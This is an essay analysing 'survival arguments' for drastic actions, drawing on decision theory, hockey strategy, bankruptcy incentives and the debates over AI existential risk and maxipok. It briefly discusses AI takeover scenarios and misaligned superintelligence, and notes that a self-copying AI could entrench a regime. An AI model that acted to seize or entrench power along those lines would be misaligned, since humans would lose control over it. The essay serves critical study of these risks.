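# Can Reasoning About Surviving Worlds Justify Risky Actions?

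## The argument and the assumptions it leaves unstated

People who make a survival argument claim that every future in which we survive some great danger includes a certain action, and conclude that we should take that action even if it does a lot of harm. People have argued this way for building powerful artificial intelligence (AI) quickly, for banning it everywhere, and for keeping whole populations under constant surveillance. The argument doesn't have to involve technology, and a lost hiker could reason the same way.

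Late in the afternoon, the hiker comes down on the wrong side of a gorge. Her map shows a single footbridge, but a flood has torn out some planks and frayed one of the cables. She reasons that every way home crosses that bridge, so if she gets home she will have crossed it, and she starts across.

She may well be right about the map. What she hasn't worked out is whether the bridge will hold, whether it would be safer in the morning, or whether anyone else is going to need it. With X standing for whatever step the argument recommends, her reasoning looks like this:

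1. Every surviving world contains X.
2. Survival matters enormously.
3. So X is justified, despite its harms.

A surviving world is a complete way things could go (a "world" in the philosopher's sense) in which the catastrophe under discussion does not happen. The catastrophe for the hiker is her own death, though in the disputes that have made the argument matter it is usually the death of everyone.

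Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI for more than two decades, did much to popularize the phrase. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he explained why he expected AI to kill everyone. "The worlds of humanity that survive have plans," he wrote, and he saw no credible plan in ours. He meant this as a diagnosis, not a justification for any particular action, and he has objected sharply to people who assume their scheme will work because otherwise everyone will die anyway.

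He had come closer to the three-step form a year earlier. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* (2021), an edited chat transcript, he wished for somewhere to run large, unpublished machine-learning projects with people he could trust. Any world that got a lucky break on the technical problem would plausibly need such a place to exploit it, so he wanted to build it now. Here X is building that place, which is cheap and harms almost nobody. That is partly why the reasoning sounds so sensible, but the same three steps can also be used to argue for a much more drastic X.

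### The danger, and the steps people defend

Step 2 is persuasive because the loss would be so large. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent loss of most of what humanity could become. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes between a severe disaster that people can recover from and the permanent loss of the conditions a viable human future needs. A war that killed a billion people would be worse than anything in history, but it would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors could rebuild.

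What counts as surviving is partly a choice. In *AI Survival Stories* (2025), the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne look a few thousand years ahead. They count humanity as failing to survive if it dies out, if its numbers collapse for thousands of years, or if AI systems become so dominant that people can no longer make meaningful choices. They count humanity as surviving if AI systems hold political power but leave people a good deal of freedom in their private lives. Many readers would say that humanity had not survived in that world. For them, fewer worlds would count as surviving, and those worlds might have different things in common.

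In the AI case, much of the danger depends on alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe two ways this can fail. Designers can specify the wrong objective, or training can reward a system for doing what the trainer wants without anyone knowing why the system does it. In the second case, the system may behave very differently in situations unlike its training. The concern is greatest for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Yudkowsky sets a low bar for alignment. In a version of his essay revised in 2025 for MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he would settle for a powerful system that carries out one decisive task with a less than fifty per cent chance of killing more than a billion people.

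People have defended very different actions by reasoning about what survival requires. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024) that democracies will have the margin of error to get through the arrival of superintelligence "only if" they keep a healthy lead in AI. Anthropic makes a milder, related argument to explain why it builds a technology it considers dangerous. It says powerful AI is coming regardless, so safety-focused developers should stay at the front, as Business Today reported in *AI could be one of the most dangerous technologies in history* (2026). Others want a worldwide moratorium on frontier AI. In terms of survival, their argument is that no world lasts once somebody builds a superintelligence that nobody can control. The argument for mass surveillance is that if some future technology gives any small group a cheap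 way to kill everyone, perhaps only a world where everybody is watched will last.

Most of these people add to the three-line argument. Aschenbrenner, for example, also explains how a lead would help: the country in front could use part of it for extra safety work. Such additions are meant to fill gaps in the basic argument, and identifying those gaps requires a few ideas from logic and probability.

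### Necessary, sufficient and likely

A necessary condition is something without which a result cannot happen, while a sufficient condition guarantees the result. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions*, water and oxygen are necessary for human life. They are not sufficient, since a planet could have plenty of both and no people. Step 1 of the survival argument likewise makes X necessary for survival but leaves open how much else survival requires.

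Some claims that something is necessary are true but nearly useless for choosing a policy. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sorts every event in which AI leads to the death of all or almost all humans into five categories, according to who, if anyone, intended it. The categories cover every case, so preventing all five is necessary for human survival. The paper calls this a tautology, and no policy follows from it.

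Claims about particular policies are more specific and easier to get wrong. Cappelen and colleagues find four main ways for humanity to survive AI. Scientific barriers might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful. Humanity might ban the research. Powerful systems might have goals that keep them from destroying us, or we might reliably detect and disable the ones that don't. Any one of these would be enough, so someone who says that every surviving world contains a ban has to explain why the other three routes are closed. A reply to the paper, *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), points out that starting from ways to survive reverses the usual order of thought, because the decision-maker first assumes that AI will destroy humanity and then asks what could save it.

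Defining X more broadly makes the claim much safer but also much less useful for deciding what to do, as when "every surviving world contains a ban" becomes "every surviving world contains a ban, or a scientific barrier, or friendly AI, or good oversight". The hiker has the same problem. Every way home crosses the bridge at some time and in some manner, perhaps tomorrow, roped to a ranger. Her argument works only if every way home means crossing it now and alone, and her map doesn't show that.

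A conditional probability is the chance that one thing is true supposing another is, and working it out is called conditioning. Cappelen and colleagues illustrate it with a castaway whose rescue depends on two shipping companies, either of which might send a boat. To find the castaway's chances, we should ask how likely company B is to send a boat if company A doesn't. Suppose each sends a boat half the time. If they decide independently, B comes in half of the cases where A fails, and the castaway has a 75% chance of rescue. If both sail only in good weather, and so always on the same days, B never comes when A fails, and the chance is only 50%, even though B still sends a boat half the time.

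The probability that a hiker crossed, given that she got home, is also different from the probability that she gets home, given that she crosses. Suppose a hundred hikers are on the wrong side of the gorge. Fifty try to cross at dusk, and thirty of them make it. The other fifty wait for daylight. Five of them die of cold in the night and forty-five try the bridge, and thirty-six get over because they can see which planks are sound. All sixty-six hikers who get home crossed the bridge, so the probability that a hiker crossed, given that she got home, is 100%. The original hiker had this figure in mind when she set out. But her probability of getting home is 60% if she crosses at dusk and 72% if she waits.

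We need values as well as probabilities to make a decision. An option's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), choosing the option that scores highest on this kind of measure is the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, which concerns picking good means to one's ends. If getting home is worth 100 to the hiker and dying is worth 0, crossing at dusk has an expected value of 60 and waiting has an expected value of 72.

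### Five assumptions

Between "every surviving world contains X" and "X is justified" the argument relies on at least five further claims, which the people making it often leave unsaid:

- X causes survival and does not merely accompany it.
- X improves the chances here, in the situation we are actually in.
- The gain outweighs the harm.
- We may impose that harm on the people who will bear it.
- The person arguing has judged all of this correctly.

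A feature can be common among survivors without helping them survive. If the far bank of the gorge is a marsh, every hiker who gets home has wet boots, but soaking her boots on the near side would not help a hiker get home. Yudkowsky's remark about plans raises the same issue. A written plan may help a world survive, or plans may appear in worlds where people already take the danger seriously, and that seriousness may be the main reason those worlds survive. He plainly doesn't think that any document will do, since in *AGI Ruin* he is somewhat scornful of organisations that would produce "a pretend plan" to look better.

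A step can cause survival in other worlds without helping in ours. The bridge may hold a light walker with a rope but give way under a heavy one with a full pack. A lead in AI might save a world whose leading government would use it to work on safety, but Rendall and colleagues argue against Aschenbrenner that the current US administration has shown little interest in whether a superintelligence would be aligned. People who feel that they must act tend not to check whether a step would work in their own world. When a participant in the 2021 chat asked about stirring up public fear of AI research, Yudkowsky answered that it reminded him of the syllogism "something must be done, this is something, therefore this must be done".

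Weighing the gain against the harm takes some arithmetic. Call the chance of survival with X *p*₁ and the chance without it *p*₀. Let *V* be the value of survival and *H* the harm that X does along the way. In terms of expected value, X is worth its harm when

(*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *V* > *H*.

Step 1 of the argument, that survival never happens without X, fixes *p*₀ at zero only if "without X" means that X never happens at all, by anyone or at any later time. If the hiker doesn't cross at dusk, she still has a 72% chance of crossing safely the next day, so *p*₁ − *p*₀ is 60% minus 72%, a loss of twelve percentage points. When the difference is negative, the enormous *V* in step 2 counts against X, so the more the hiker's life is worth, the stronger her reason not to cross at dusk.

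So far the hiker has risked only her own life. But a second walker might be asleep in a hut on the same bank, and the bridge might bear only one more crossing. The sum might still favour her crossing if, for example, she has children at home and the sleeper has a better chance of lasting until help arrives. Whether she may take the bridge without waking him is a separate question, and many people would say no whatever the sum. The large cases also affect people who haven't agreed to what is done. A race to build advanced AI exposes everyone on Earth to its risks, including those who never wanted it built. A ban might deprive sick people of treatments that AI would have found, and universal surveillance takes privacy from billions of people who were never going to hurt anybody.

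The hiker's own judgement may also be wrong. Her map may be ten years old, and there may be a ford a mile upstream. Step 1 is a claim about every route, so one overlooked route makes it false, and she is looking for routes while cold, tired and badly wanting to be home. Yudkowsky concedes in *AGI Ruin* that some of his own analysis is certainly mistaken, "though not necessarily in a hopeful direction". Small doubts also add up. Suppose she is 80% sure that crossing causes survival, 80% sure that it would help her tonight, 80% sure that the gain outweighs the harm, and 80% sure that she has the right to impose that harm. If those doubts are independent, she should be only about 41% sure that all four assumptions hold.

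## When lost worlds can be left out of the calculation

Survival arguments are appealing partly because they seem to make a hopeless problem smaller. The reasoning is that nothing we do matters in worlds that are doomed anyway, so we may as well ignore them and do whatever works in the rest. This shortcut is sometimes sound, and ice hockey has a good example. To see when it works, it helps to sort worlds by what X does in them as well as by how they end.

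### Four kinds of world

For any possible world we can ask whether humanity survives there if we do X, and whether it survives there if we don't. The answers give four kinds of world:

| | Survival without X | Catastrophe without X |
|---|---|---|
| Survival with X | safe | saved |
| Catastrophe with X | ruined | lost |

X makes no difference to survival in the safe worlds or the lost ones. It matters in the saved worlds, which survive only because of it, and in the ruined worlds, which would have survived without it.

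Epidemiologists sort people in much the same way. *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* describes how Sander Greenland and James Robins, in 1986, divided people by how they respond to something that may cause a disease. Some people are "doomed" and get the disease with or without the exposure, some are immune, some get it only with the exposure, and some get it only without. Greenland and Robins explain in *Identifiability, exchangeability and confounding revisited* (2009) that we can't tell which type a person is, because we see at most one of the two outcomes, with the exposure or without it. The same is true of worlds, and we can observe only one of them.

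If we do X, humanity survives in the safe worlds and the saved ones. If we don't, it survives in the safe worlds and the ruined ones. The safe worlds appear on both sides and cancel, so X changes the chance of survival by the share of worlds it saves minus the share it ruins. Multiply that by *V*, the value of survival, take off the harm, and the result is:

change in expected value = (share saved − share ruined) × *V* − expected harm of X.

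The expected harm is an average over all four kinds of world, which will matter shortly.

Among the hikers at the gorge, the share saved by crossing at dusk is 12 percentage points smaller than the share ruined by it. A saved hiker might be one who would have died of cold in the night. A ruined one would have spotted the rotten plank by daylight. The difference would be the same whether crossing at dusk saved nobody and ruined 12% or saved 28% and ruined 40%.

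These two groups have the same expected value, but they differ for someone who thinks it worse to kill a person who would have lived than to fail to rescue one who would have died. In *Unit Selection*, Li and Pearl (2022) give each of the four types a payoff. They show that the two survival rates determine the average payoff if nobody is ruined, or if the payoffs for "saved" and "ruined" add up to the same total as those for "safe" and "lost". With +*V* for a saved world, −*V* for a ruined one and nothing for the others, both totals are zero and the formula above works. If a ruined world counts as −2*V*, the totals differ and the formula fails. In one of their invented examples, a vaccine raises the share of people who stay healthy by 30 percentage points in one group and 40 in another, but it also causes 5% of the first group and 25% of the second to catch a virus they would otherwise have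 avoided.

None of this requires the worlds to be deterministic. Greenland and Robins note that researchers can replace fixed outcomes with probabilities. A lost world is then one where the probability of survival is zero whatever we do, and a world where X raises that probability from 10% to 15% counts as a twentieth of a saved world.

### Two conditions

Let *d* be the total probability of the lost worlds, and compare X with some alternative, Y. Suppose that things go equally well in the lost worlds whichever we choose, and call their value *k*. If *x* and *y* are the average values of the two options in all the other worlds, then:

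expected value of X = *d* × *k* + (1 − *d*) × *x*

expected value of Y = *d* × *k* + (1 − *d*) × *y*

Subtracting the second line from the first cancels the lost worlds' contribution and leaves (1 − *d*) × (*x* − *y*), which is positive whenever *x* is bigger than *y*. So even if 99.9% of worlds are lost, the option that does better in the remaining 0.1% is better overall.

This is the valid core of the survival argument, and it depends on two conditions. Every option must be equally good in the lost worlds, so that *k* is the same whichever option is chosen. The choice must also not change which worlds are lost, so that *d* stays the same.

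The rule for leaving out lost worlds is a version of the sure-thing principle, which the statistician Leonard Savage introduced in 1954. Baccelli and Hartmann (2023) give his formal statement of one part of it in *The Sure-Thing Principle*. If two options have the same results whenever some event happens, the choice between them depends only on their results when it doesn't happen.

Savage illustrated the principle with a businessman who would buy a property if he knew the Democrats were going to win the next presidential election, and would also buy it if he knew the Republicans were going to win. He therefore buys without waiting to find out. Pearl (2016), in an article also called *The Sure-Thing Principle*, retells a counterexample by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. In this version, the election is for mayor, buying the property would help the Democrat win, and the businessman expects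 the Democrat to be a disaster for the city. Buying might then be a good deal after the election, whoever has won, but a terrible one before it. Pearl repairs the principle by applying it only when the act does not affect how likely the event is.

Survival arguments can go wrong in the same way, because X is meant to change which worlds survive. We therefore can't conclude that we should do X just because it looks good in the worlds where we survive and can't matter in the worlds where we don't. Imagine ten equally likely worlds that would all survive without X. Nine are worth 100 each and one is worth 10, so the average is 91. If X destroys the worst world, the average surviving world is worth 100, so X looks like an improvement to anyone who studies only survivors, even though the total has fallen from 910 to 900. Pearl describes a medical version, in which better detection moves some people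 from the healthy group to the sick group. Average life span appears to rise in both groups although treatment hasn't improved.

Sorting worlds into the four kinds avoids this mistake, because a world counts as lost only if it ends in catastrophe under every option. Whether a world is lost therefore depends on which options are listed. A hiker whose situation looks hopeless when her only options are to cross now or cross at dawn may still be saved if she can also signal for help with a whistle.

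The condition that every option be equally good in the lost worlds is easier to overlook. People in a lost world are alive until the catastrophe, which may be thirty years away, and they have to live with whatever we do in the meantime. Doctors face the same problem with a harsh drug that cures 2% of patients with a fatal disease. The other 98% still die, and they spend their last months sick from the drug.

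Leaving such people out can reverse an answer. Suppose that living under universal surveillance does 1 unit of harm and that survival is worth 50. Ninety per cent of worlds are lost, while surveillance saves 2% and ruins 1%, for a net gain of 1% of 50, or 0.5. Everybody in every world lives under the surveillance, so the expected harm is 1 and the policy does 0.5 more harm than good. Someone who drops the lost worlds counts the harm in only a tenth of cases, gets 0.1, and finds that the policy does 0.4 more good than harm. If survival were worth a million units instead of 50, both methods would favor surveillance, so whether dropping the lost worlds changes the answer depends on the size of *V*.

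### When the premise might be false

In practice nobody knows the four shares. People usually have a premise, "only X can save us", and some degree of confidence in it. Suppose that if the premise is true, X raises our chance of survival from 0 to 2%. If it is false, X is drastic enough to cut our chance from 30% to 20%.

| Confidence that only X can save us | Survival without X | Survival with X | Change (percentage points) |
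|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.0% | 3.8% | +0.8 |
| 83.3% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 0 |
| 80% | 6.0% | 5.6% | −0.4 |
| 50% | 15.0% | 11.0% | −4.0 |

So a person who is 80% sure that only X can save us should not do X, because X adds only two percentage points to our chance of survival if that premise is true and subtracts ten if it is false. With confidence *c* in the premise, the expected change is 2*c* − 10(1 − *c*), which is zero when *c* is ten-twelfths, or about 83%. The break-even point would fall to 50% if X were more effective and raised survival from 0 to 10% when the premise was true.

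If we are 90% confident in the premise, our whole 3% chance of surviving without X comes from worlds where the premise is false. With X, our chance of surviving is 3.8%, and 2 percentage points of that still come from those worlds. Someone who says "if I'm wrong about this, fine, but let's plan for the case where I'm right" leaves out more than half of our chance of survival.

The table also leaves out the harm that X does. If that harm comes to 1% of the value of survival, the break-even point rises to about 92%, and being 90% sure is no longer enough.

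### Pulling the goalkeeper

When an ice hockey team is losing near the end of a game, the coach may replace the goalkeeper with an extra attacker, leaving the net empty. In *Pulling the Goalie*, Asness and Brown (2018) worked out when a coach should do this, using scoring figures from the 2015–16 National Hockey League (NHL) season.

With both goalkeepers in place, each team has a 0.65% chance of scoring in any ten seconds. When one team pulls its goalkeeper, its own chance rises to 1.97% and its opponents' chance rises to 4.30%, so its expected goal difference gets worse. But teams play for league points, and a team that loses in normal time gets none, whatever the margin. A win is worth two points. Asness and Brown value a tie at the end of normal time at 1.5 points, because the game then goes to overtime, where the winner gets two points and the loser still gets one.

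A team that is one goal down with ten seconds to play can earn points only by equalising, which card players would call its only "out". Pulling the goalkeeper triples its chance of a tie and raises its expected points from about 0.01 to 0.03. Most of the extra goals it lets in come in games it would have lost anyway, so they don't reduce its points.

Earlier in the game, the calculation also has to include games that pulling the goalkeeper could ruin. With fifteen minutes left, a team one goal down has a decent chance of equalising with its goalkeeper in place, and conceding a second goal would spoil that chance. Asness and Brown account for this by working backwards from the final whistle in ten-second steps. At each step they compare the expected points from pulling the goalkeeper now and from waiting, assuming the team makes the best choice at every later step.

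A team one goal down should pull its goalkeeper with 6 minutes 10 seconds left. At the time, NHL coaches commonly waited until the last minute or so. A team two goals down should do it with 13 minutes left and, if it scores, put the goalkeeper back until 6:10 remains. Compared with never pulling the goalkeeper, this policy adds about 0.05 points a game, or roughly four points over an 82-game season. Two teams that missed the playoffs in 2015–16 would have made them with four more points.

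It is more certain that coaches wait too long than exactly when they should pull the goalie. An earlier draft of the paper used the wrong scoring rates for an empty net and gave 5:40. All the older studies that Asness and Brown review find that coaches wait too long, but most put the best moment between a minute and a half and four minutes before the end. In Asness and Brown's model, waiting until the last minute would be about right only if the extra attacker's chance of scoring were 60% lower.

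The argument is valid because every defeat is worth almost the same, though the league does use goal difference as the final tiebreaker for playoff places. The model also includes the games lost because of the empty net.

For the coach, however, some defeats are worse than others. Asness and Brown point out that if he pulls his goalkeeper at 0–2 with ten minutes to go and loses 0–5, everyone will criticise him. If he waits until the final minute and loses 1–2, he can say that the game was close and his team was unlucky. They suggest this is one reason why coaches wait so long to pull the goalkeeper.

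### Gambling for resurrection

If any defeat will cost the leader of a country that is losing a war his job, a crushing defeat is no worse for him personally than a mild one, so he may as well fight on in the hope of a lucky turn. Political scientists call this gambling for resurrection.

Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, traced the behaviour to the way citizens control their leaders. A leader usually knows much more than the public about a foreign conflict, so the public can't tell whether his decisions were wise when he made them and has to judge him by how the war turns out. Removing leaders who lose discourages reckless wars. Once a war is going badly, though, the same threat gives the leader a reason to continue it when well-informed citizens would stop. Prorok found some evidence of this in *Leader Incentives and Civil War Outcomes* (2016).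 In civil wars between 1980 and 2011, leaders who feared punishment tended to keep fighting rather than negotiate.

The owners of a nearly bankrupt company can be in the same position. Say the company has $80 million and owes $100 million. If it closes today, the creditors get the $80 million and the owners get nothing. The owners could instead put everything into a venture with a 10% chance of turning the $80 million into $150 million and a 90% chance of leaving only $20 million. That would leave the company with $33 million on average, so it's a bad investment. But if the venture succeeds, the owners keep the $50 million that remains after paying the creditors. If it fails, they lose nothing, because the law doesn't make them pay the company's debts. Their expected gain is $5 million, while the creditors' expected payment drops from $80 million to $28 million.

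Asness and Brown compare pulling the goalkeeper to holding a stock option that is about to expire worthless, and the owners' shares are much like that option. The option holder wants the share price to swing as widely as possible, because they lose nothing more if it falls and make money if it rises enough. The hockey team can reason this way because a heavier defeat is no worse for it than a narrow one. The company's owners can do so only if they ignore the creditors' losses, and the leader only if he ignores the harm to his soldiers.

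The people harmed by a drastic step to prevent extinction might otherwise have lived for decades, even if the person proposing it may feel, like the hockey coach, that there is nothing to lose because everyone is going to die anyway. Whether anyone may make that bet on their behalf is a moral question, but the calculation should include their losses whatever the answer.

### The doomed climber

The belief that failure is certain can also make caution look reckless. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne's *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (2024) describes a rock climber who is sure to fall. She is four feet off the ground and wants chalk for her hands, which would help her climb higher but wouldn't prevent the fall. She will break a few bones if we refuse, but she may die if we give her the chalk.

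The argument about AI has the same structure. Its premises are:

- AI safety will certainly fail at some point.
- The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to go.
- Safety measures postpone the first failure, so we should expect AI to be more powerful when it comes.
- We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

It follows that we shouldn't take the safety measures. The authors present this as a puzzle because the argument seems sound, but most people find its conclusion incredible. The authors think the argument is surprisingly hard to answer. They exempt ordinary precautions such as sterilising surgical instruments, because sterilising the instruments doesn't make them more dangerous over time.

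This argument considers only the worlds where we are bound to fail, which are the worlds a survival argument ignores. If failure is certain, no worlds are saved, so the main benefit of a safety measure is zero whatever the measure is, and only the harm of falling from a greater height is left.

So the argument depends mainly on its first premise, but a little doubt about that premise may not be enough to overturn the conclusion. Suppose a fall from four feet does 1 unit of harm and a fall from high up does 100. We should then give the climber chalk only if it gives them more than a 99% chance of reaching the top. If the low fall already does 50 units of harm, any chance above 50% is enough. The AI case therefore also depends on how bad the first failure would be without any safety work. Someone who expects that failure to be nearly as bad as the later one can support safety measures even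 if they think the measures have only a modest chance of working.

Cappelen and colleagues give several reasons to expect failure. Safety measures depend on fallible people and devices, and near-perfect safety takes far finer control than doing damage does. If AI were powerful enough to help with safety, its ability to harm us might sometimes exceed its ability to protect us, and one such period could be enough to cause failure. These are good reasons to think that the risk in any given year will never be zero, but they don't show that failure is certain. A steady 1% risk each year adds up to a 63% chance of failure over a century, and the chance approaches certainty if that risk continues forever. But if the risk starts at 1% and halves every year, the total never reaches 2%. Cappelen and colleagues think safety is unlikely to improve that quickly, though others may reasonably dispute that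 forecast.

The climber could also come down. In a LessWrong thread on *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, one commenter objected that the central safety measure people argue for is pausing or halting AI development, which is nothing like chalk. At the end, the paper does list a ban on some AI research among the policies its argument might support. It also describes a climb with handles fixed to the rock. The handles help the climber get higher, but she can also grab them as she falls, so the higher climb may be safer.

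Focusing on the *first* failure also causes trouble, as one of the paper's own examples shows. A terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and we can save only the village. If we do, the first successful attack will kill 30,000 people instead of 2,000. Obviously we should save the village anyway. The paper accepts this but replies that the future of AI isn't so fixed, and that complete confidence in an AI Armageddon would be implausible.

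Given that reply, it matters which failure is supposed to be certain. Cappelen and colleagues define a failure of AI safety as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. Such an event will plausibly happen sooner or later. But humanity could recover from it, so a world where it happens may still be a surviving world, and a safety measure that can't prevent every such disaster might still prevent extinction.

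## How much survival is worth, and how small a chance can count

The formula for the gain from X represents the value of survival with a single number, *V*. Whoever uses the formula has to supply *V*, and people who make survival arguments tend to make it enormous. They have a serious reason for this, but it needs checking, because a big enough *V* makes almost any harm look small.

### Why survival might come first

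The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the reason in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). If our descendants settle other star systems, they could live there for billions of years and far outnumber everyone who has lived so far. Bostrom argued that someone who wants as many good lives as possible, no matter when, should care more about preventing extinction than about settling space quickly. Starlight goes unused while we wait, but a few years' delay would lose only a tiny fraction of a future that long, whereas extinction would lose all of it. On his figures, lowering the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

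The argument doesn't depend on space travel. In 2013 Bostrom considered a future in which a billion people at a time live on Earth for another billion years. That makes about ten quadrillion lives of a hundred years each. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would save, on average, a hundred million lives.

Nick Bostrom recommended that people trying to do good impartially maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He called this rule of thumb maxipok.

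### Safer but worse

Someone who follows maxipok treats every surviving world alike. William MacAskill and Guive Assadi think this is a mistake, and in Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) they separate two things that an action can change. If a catastrophe counts as zero, then:

value of an action = (chance of survival if we take it) × (average value of the future if we take it and survive)

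In their example, small terrorist groups could use advanced bioweapons to kill everyone, and governments are deciding whether to form a strong world government. This government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero, but it would also entrench authoritarian rule and make the entire future 5% worse.

| | Chance of survival | Value if we survive | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
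| No world government | 99% | 100 | 99 |
| World government | 100% | 95 | 95 |

Anyone following maxipok would choose the world government, which gains 1 unit by making survival certain and loses 5 by making the future worse. If the weapons had posed a 10% risk, the expected value would have been 90 without the world government and 95 with it, so the world government would have been the better choice.

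People who are pessimistic about survival can rationally accept a bigger sacrifice for the same percentage-point gain in its probability. Raising the chance of survival from 99% to 100% makes up for a 1% cut in the value of the future, while raising it from 10% to 11% makes up for a cut of about 9%. So two people who agree about how bad a regime would be, and how many percentage points it would add to our chance of survival, can still disagree about whether to set it up if they start from different estimates of that chance.

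The example also depends on the regime lasting, since a bad century hardly matters compared with a billion good years. MacAskill and Assadi think advanced AI could make a regime permanent. An AI system that enforces a constitution could copy itself exactly, keep backups and check that its goals hadn't drifted.

Maxipok would be safe to follow if futures came in only two kinds, superb and nearly worthless. Bostrom has suggested that this may be roughly true, because a good enough civilisation might keep improving until it is close to the best possible. MacAskill and Assadi object that an immortal dictator could learn what is good and not care about it. They add that groups with different values might divide up space, so that some of it goes to excellent uses and the rest is more or less wasted. The value of the future would then depend on how much space went to excellent uses.

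That is a strong case against a sharp divide, but it doesn't show that people should drop the rule. One commenter on *Against Maxipok*, an Effective Altruism (EA) Forum summary of the paper, objected that a heuristic has to be compared with other heuristics, and that a few wrong answers aren't enough to reject it. Another thought that maxipok was easier to coordinate around. The United States, China and Russia might agree not to end the world, but they are much less likely to agree on which values should last forever.

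### Better Futures and the replies

MacAskill had made a more general case in August 2025, in a series of essays called *Better Futures*. Forethought's *Supplement* (2025), written with Philip Trammell, defines "surviving" as nothing happening this century to fix the value of the future near zero. It defines "flourishing" as how good the future will be on average if we survive, as a share of the best we could feasibly achieve.

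Suppose we have an 80% chance of surviving, and flourishing is 10%, meaning that if we survive, the future is worth 10% of the best feasible one. The expected value of the future is then 8% of the best feasible. An extra percentage point of survival raises that to 8.1%, and an extra point of flourishing raises it to 8.8%, a gain eight times as large. MacAskill and Trammell prefer to compare a 1% reduction in each shortfall. The shortfall is 90 points for flourishing and 20 for survival, so by that measure the gain from flourishing is 36 times as large.

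These results depend on guesses about the two factors, and raising the smaller one by a point always adds more value than raising the larger one by a point. For someone who puts survival at 5% and flourishing at 50%, an extra point of survival is worth ten times as much as an extra point of flourishing. In Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, MacAskill accepts that the argument fails for people who think doom very likely. It also fails for anyone who thinks a peaceful world of a hundred billion happy people would be about as good as a future can get.

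The *Supplement* makes another point that affects *V*. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. In a well-run world, the risk of catastrophe is 2% and flourishing is 19%. In a badly run one, the risk is 38% and flourishing is 1%. Average flourishing is 10%, but if we learn that our action prevented a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that we live in the badly run world, and expected flourishing falls to 1.9%. The right *V* for a survival argument is the value of the worlds that X saves, which may be much lower than the value of surviving worlds in general.

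Most of the people who still put survival first argue that we don't know how to improve the distant future. The EA Forum post *But is increasing the value of futures tractable?* argues that we have a fair idea of what might wipe us out and some ways to prevent it, but nobody has a record of steering a civilisation for thousands of years. A policy might also help some futures and harm others. A participant in the forum's *Discussion Thread* on the same question worried about choosing the wrong goal, since a vision of the future that seemed fine a century ago would probably look bad today.

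Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, added that the effects of most of what we do fade within years or centuries, but extinction is permanent. MacAskill replied that few catastrophes would be that final. He thinks that in most worlds where AI takes power from humanity, some humans live on and the AI spreads to the stars, so the question is who guides the future. He put the chance that an event by 2100 stops Earth-originating life from ever reaching the stars at less than 1%. Much of this disagreement is about what counts as surviving, because many people would call an AI takeover a failure to survive even if the AI later filled the galaxy.

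MacAskill and Trammell concede that work on flourishing may be ten to a hundred times less tractable. They think it is neglected enough to make up for that, but they call tractability their least certain estimate, and it is the weakest part of their case. The argument against maxipok doesn't depend on that estimate, because we might be able to recognise a step that would entrench a bad civilisation even if we had no idea how to build a superb one.

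### Pascal's mugging

An unarmed man stops you in the street and asks for your wallet. If you hand it over, he says, he will come back tomorrow and use magic to give you ten trillion extra days of happy life. You think there is one chance in a trillion that he is telling the truth. That makes his offer worth ten happy days on average, and losing the wallet would spoil one day at most. If you lower your estimate, he can make up for it by promising more days.

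Yudkowsky named this problem Pascal's mugging in 2007, after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of infinite happiness in heaven is worth betting on. Bostrom later wrote it up as a dialogue in which Pascal loses his wallet.

A survival argument can have the same structure even if nobody is trying to cheat. If ten quadrillion future lives are at stake, a policy that kills fifty million people still saves more lives in expectation than it takes if it lowers the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point. If there is no limit on the number of future lives, the argument can justify any harm for any reduction in that risk, however small.

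People who work on existential risk often reply that the probabilities aren't tiny. MacAskill cites a forecast of about 4% for extinction this century from the website Metaculus, and the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of 16% for existential catastrophe of any kind. These are estimates of the danger, but a survival argument needs an estimate of how much X reduces it, and a single step might change a 16% risk by very little.

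A very small estimate is also hard to trust, even for someone who accepts the arithmetic. The relevant figure is the share of worlds saved minus the share ruined. If X is supposed to save one world in a hundred million, we have to be sure that it doesn't ruin two. Nobody can forecast the effects of a drastic policy that precisely, so even whether X saves more worlds than it ruins is a guess.

### Accepting the conclusion, or paying to avoid it

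Philosophers call a theory "fanatical" if it ranks any chance of a large enough prize, however tiny, above any sure thing, however good. Most people want to avoid fanaticism, but *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, 2024) shows how hard that is.

You are dying and hold a ticket that guarantees one more happy year. You may swap it for a ticket that gives you ten years with a probability of 99.9%. Each further swap multiplies the prize by ten and your chance of getting it by 0.999. After ten thousand swaps, you have about a 1 in 22,000 chance of a life too long to imagine, and otherwise you die tonight. Each swap looks sensible, but the final ticket looks like a terrible exchange for a guaranteed year.

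Beckstead and Thomas conclude that every theory has one of three unattractive features. If it is reckless, you should make all the swaps. If it is timid, you may at some point turn down a vastly larger prize to avoid a tiny extra risk. If it is neither, it has to allow each ticket to be better than the last without the final one being better than the first.

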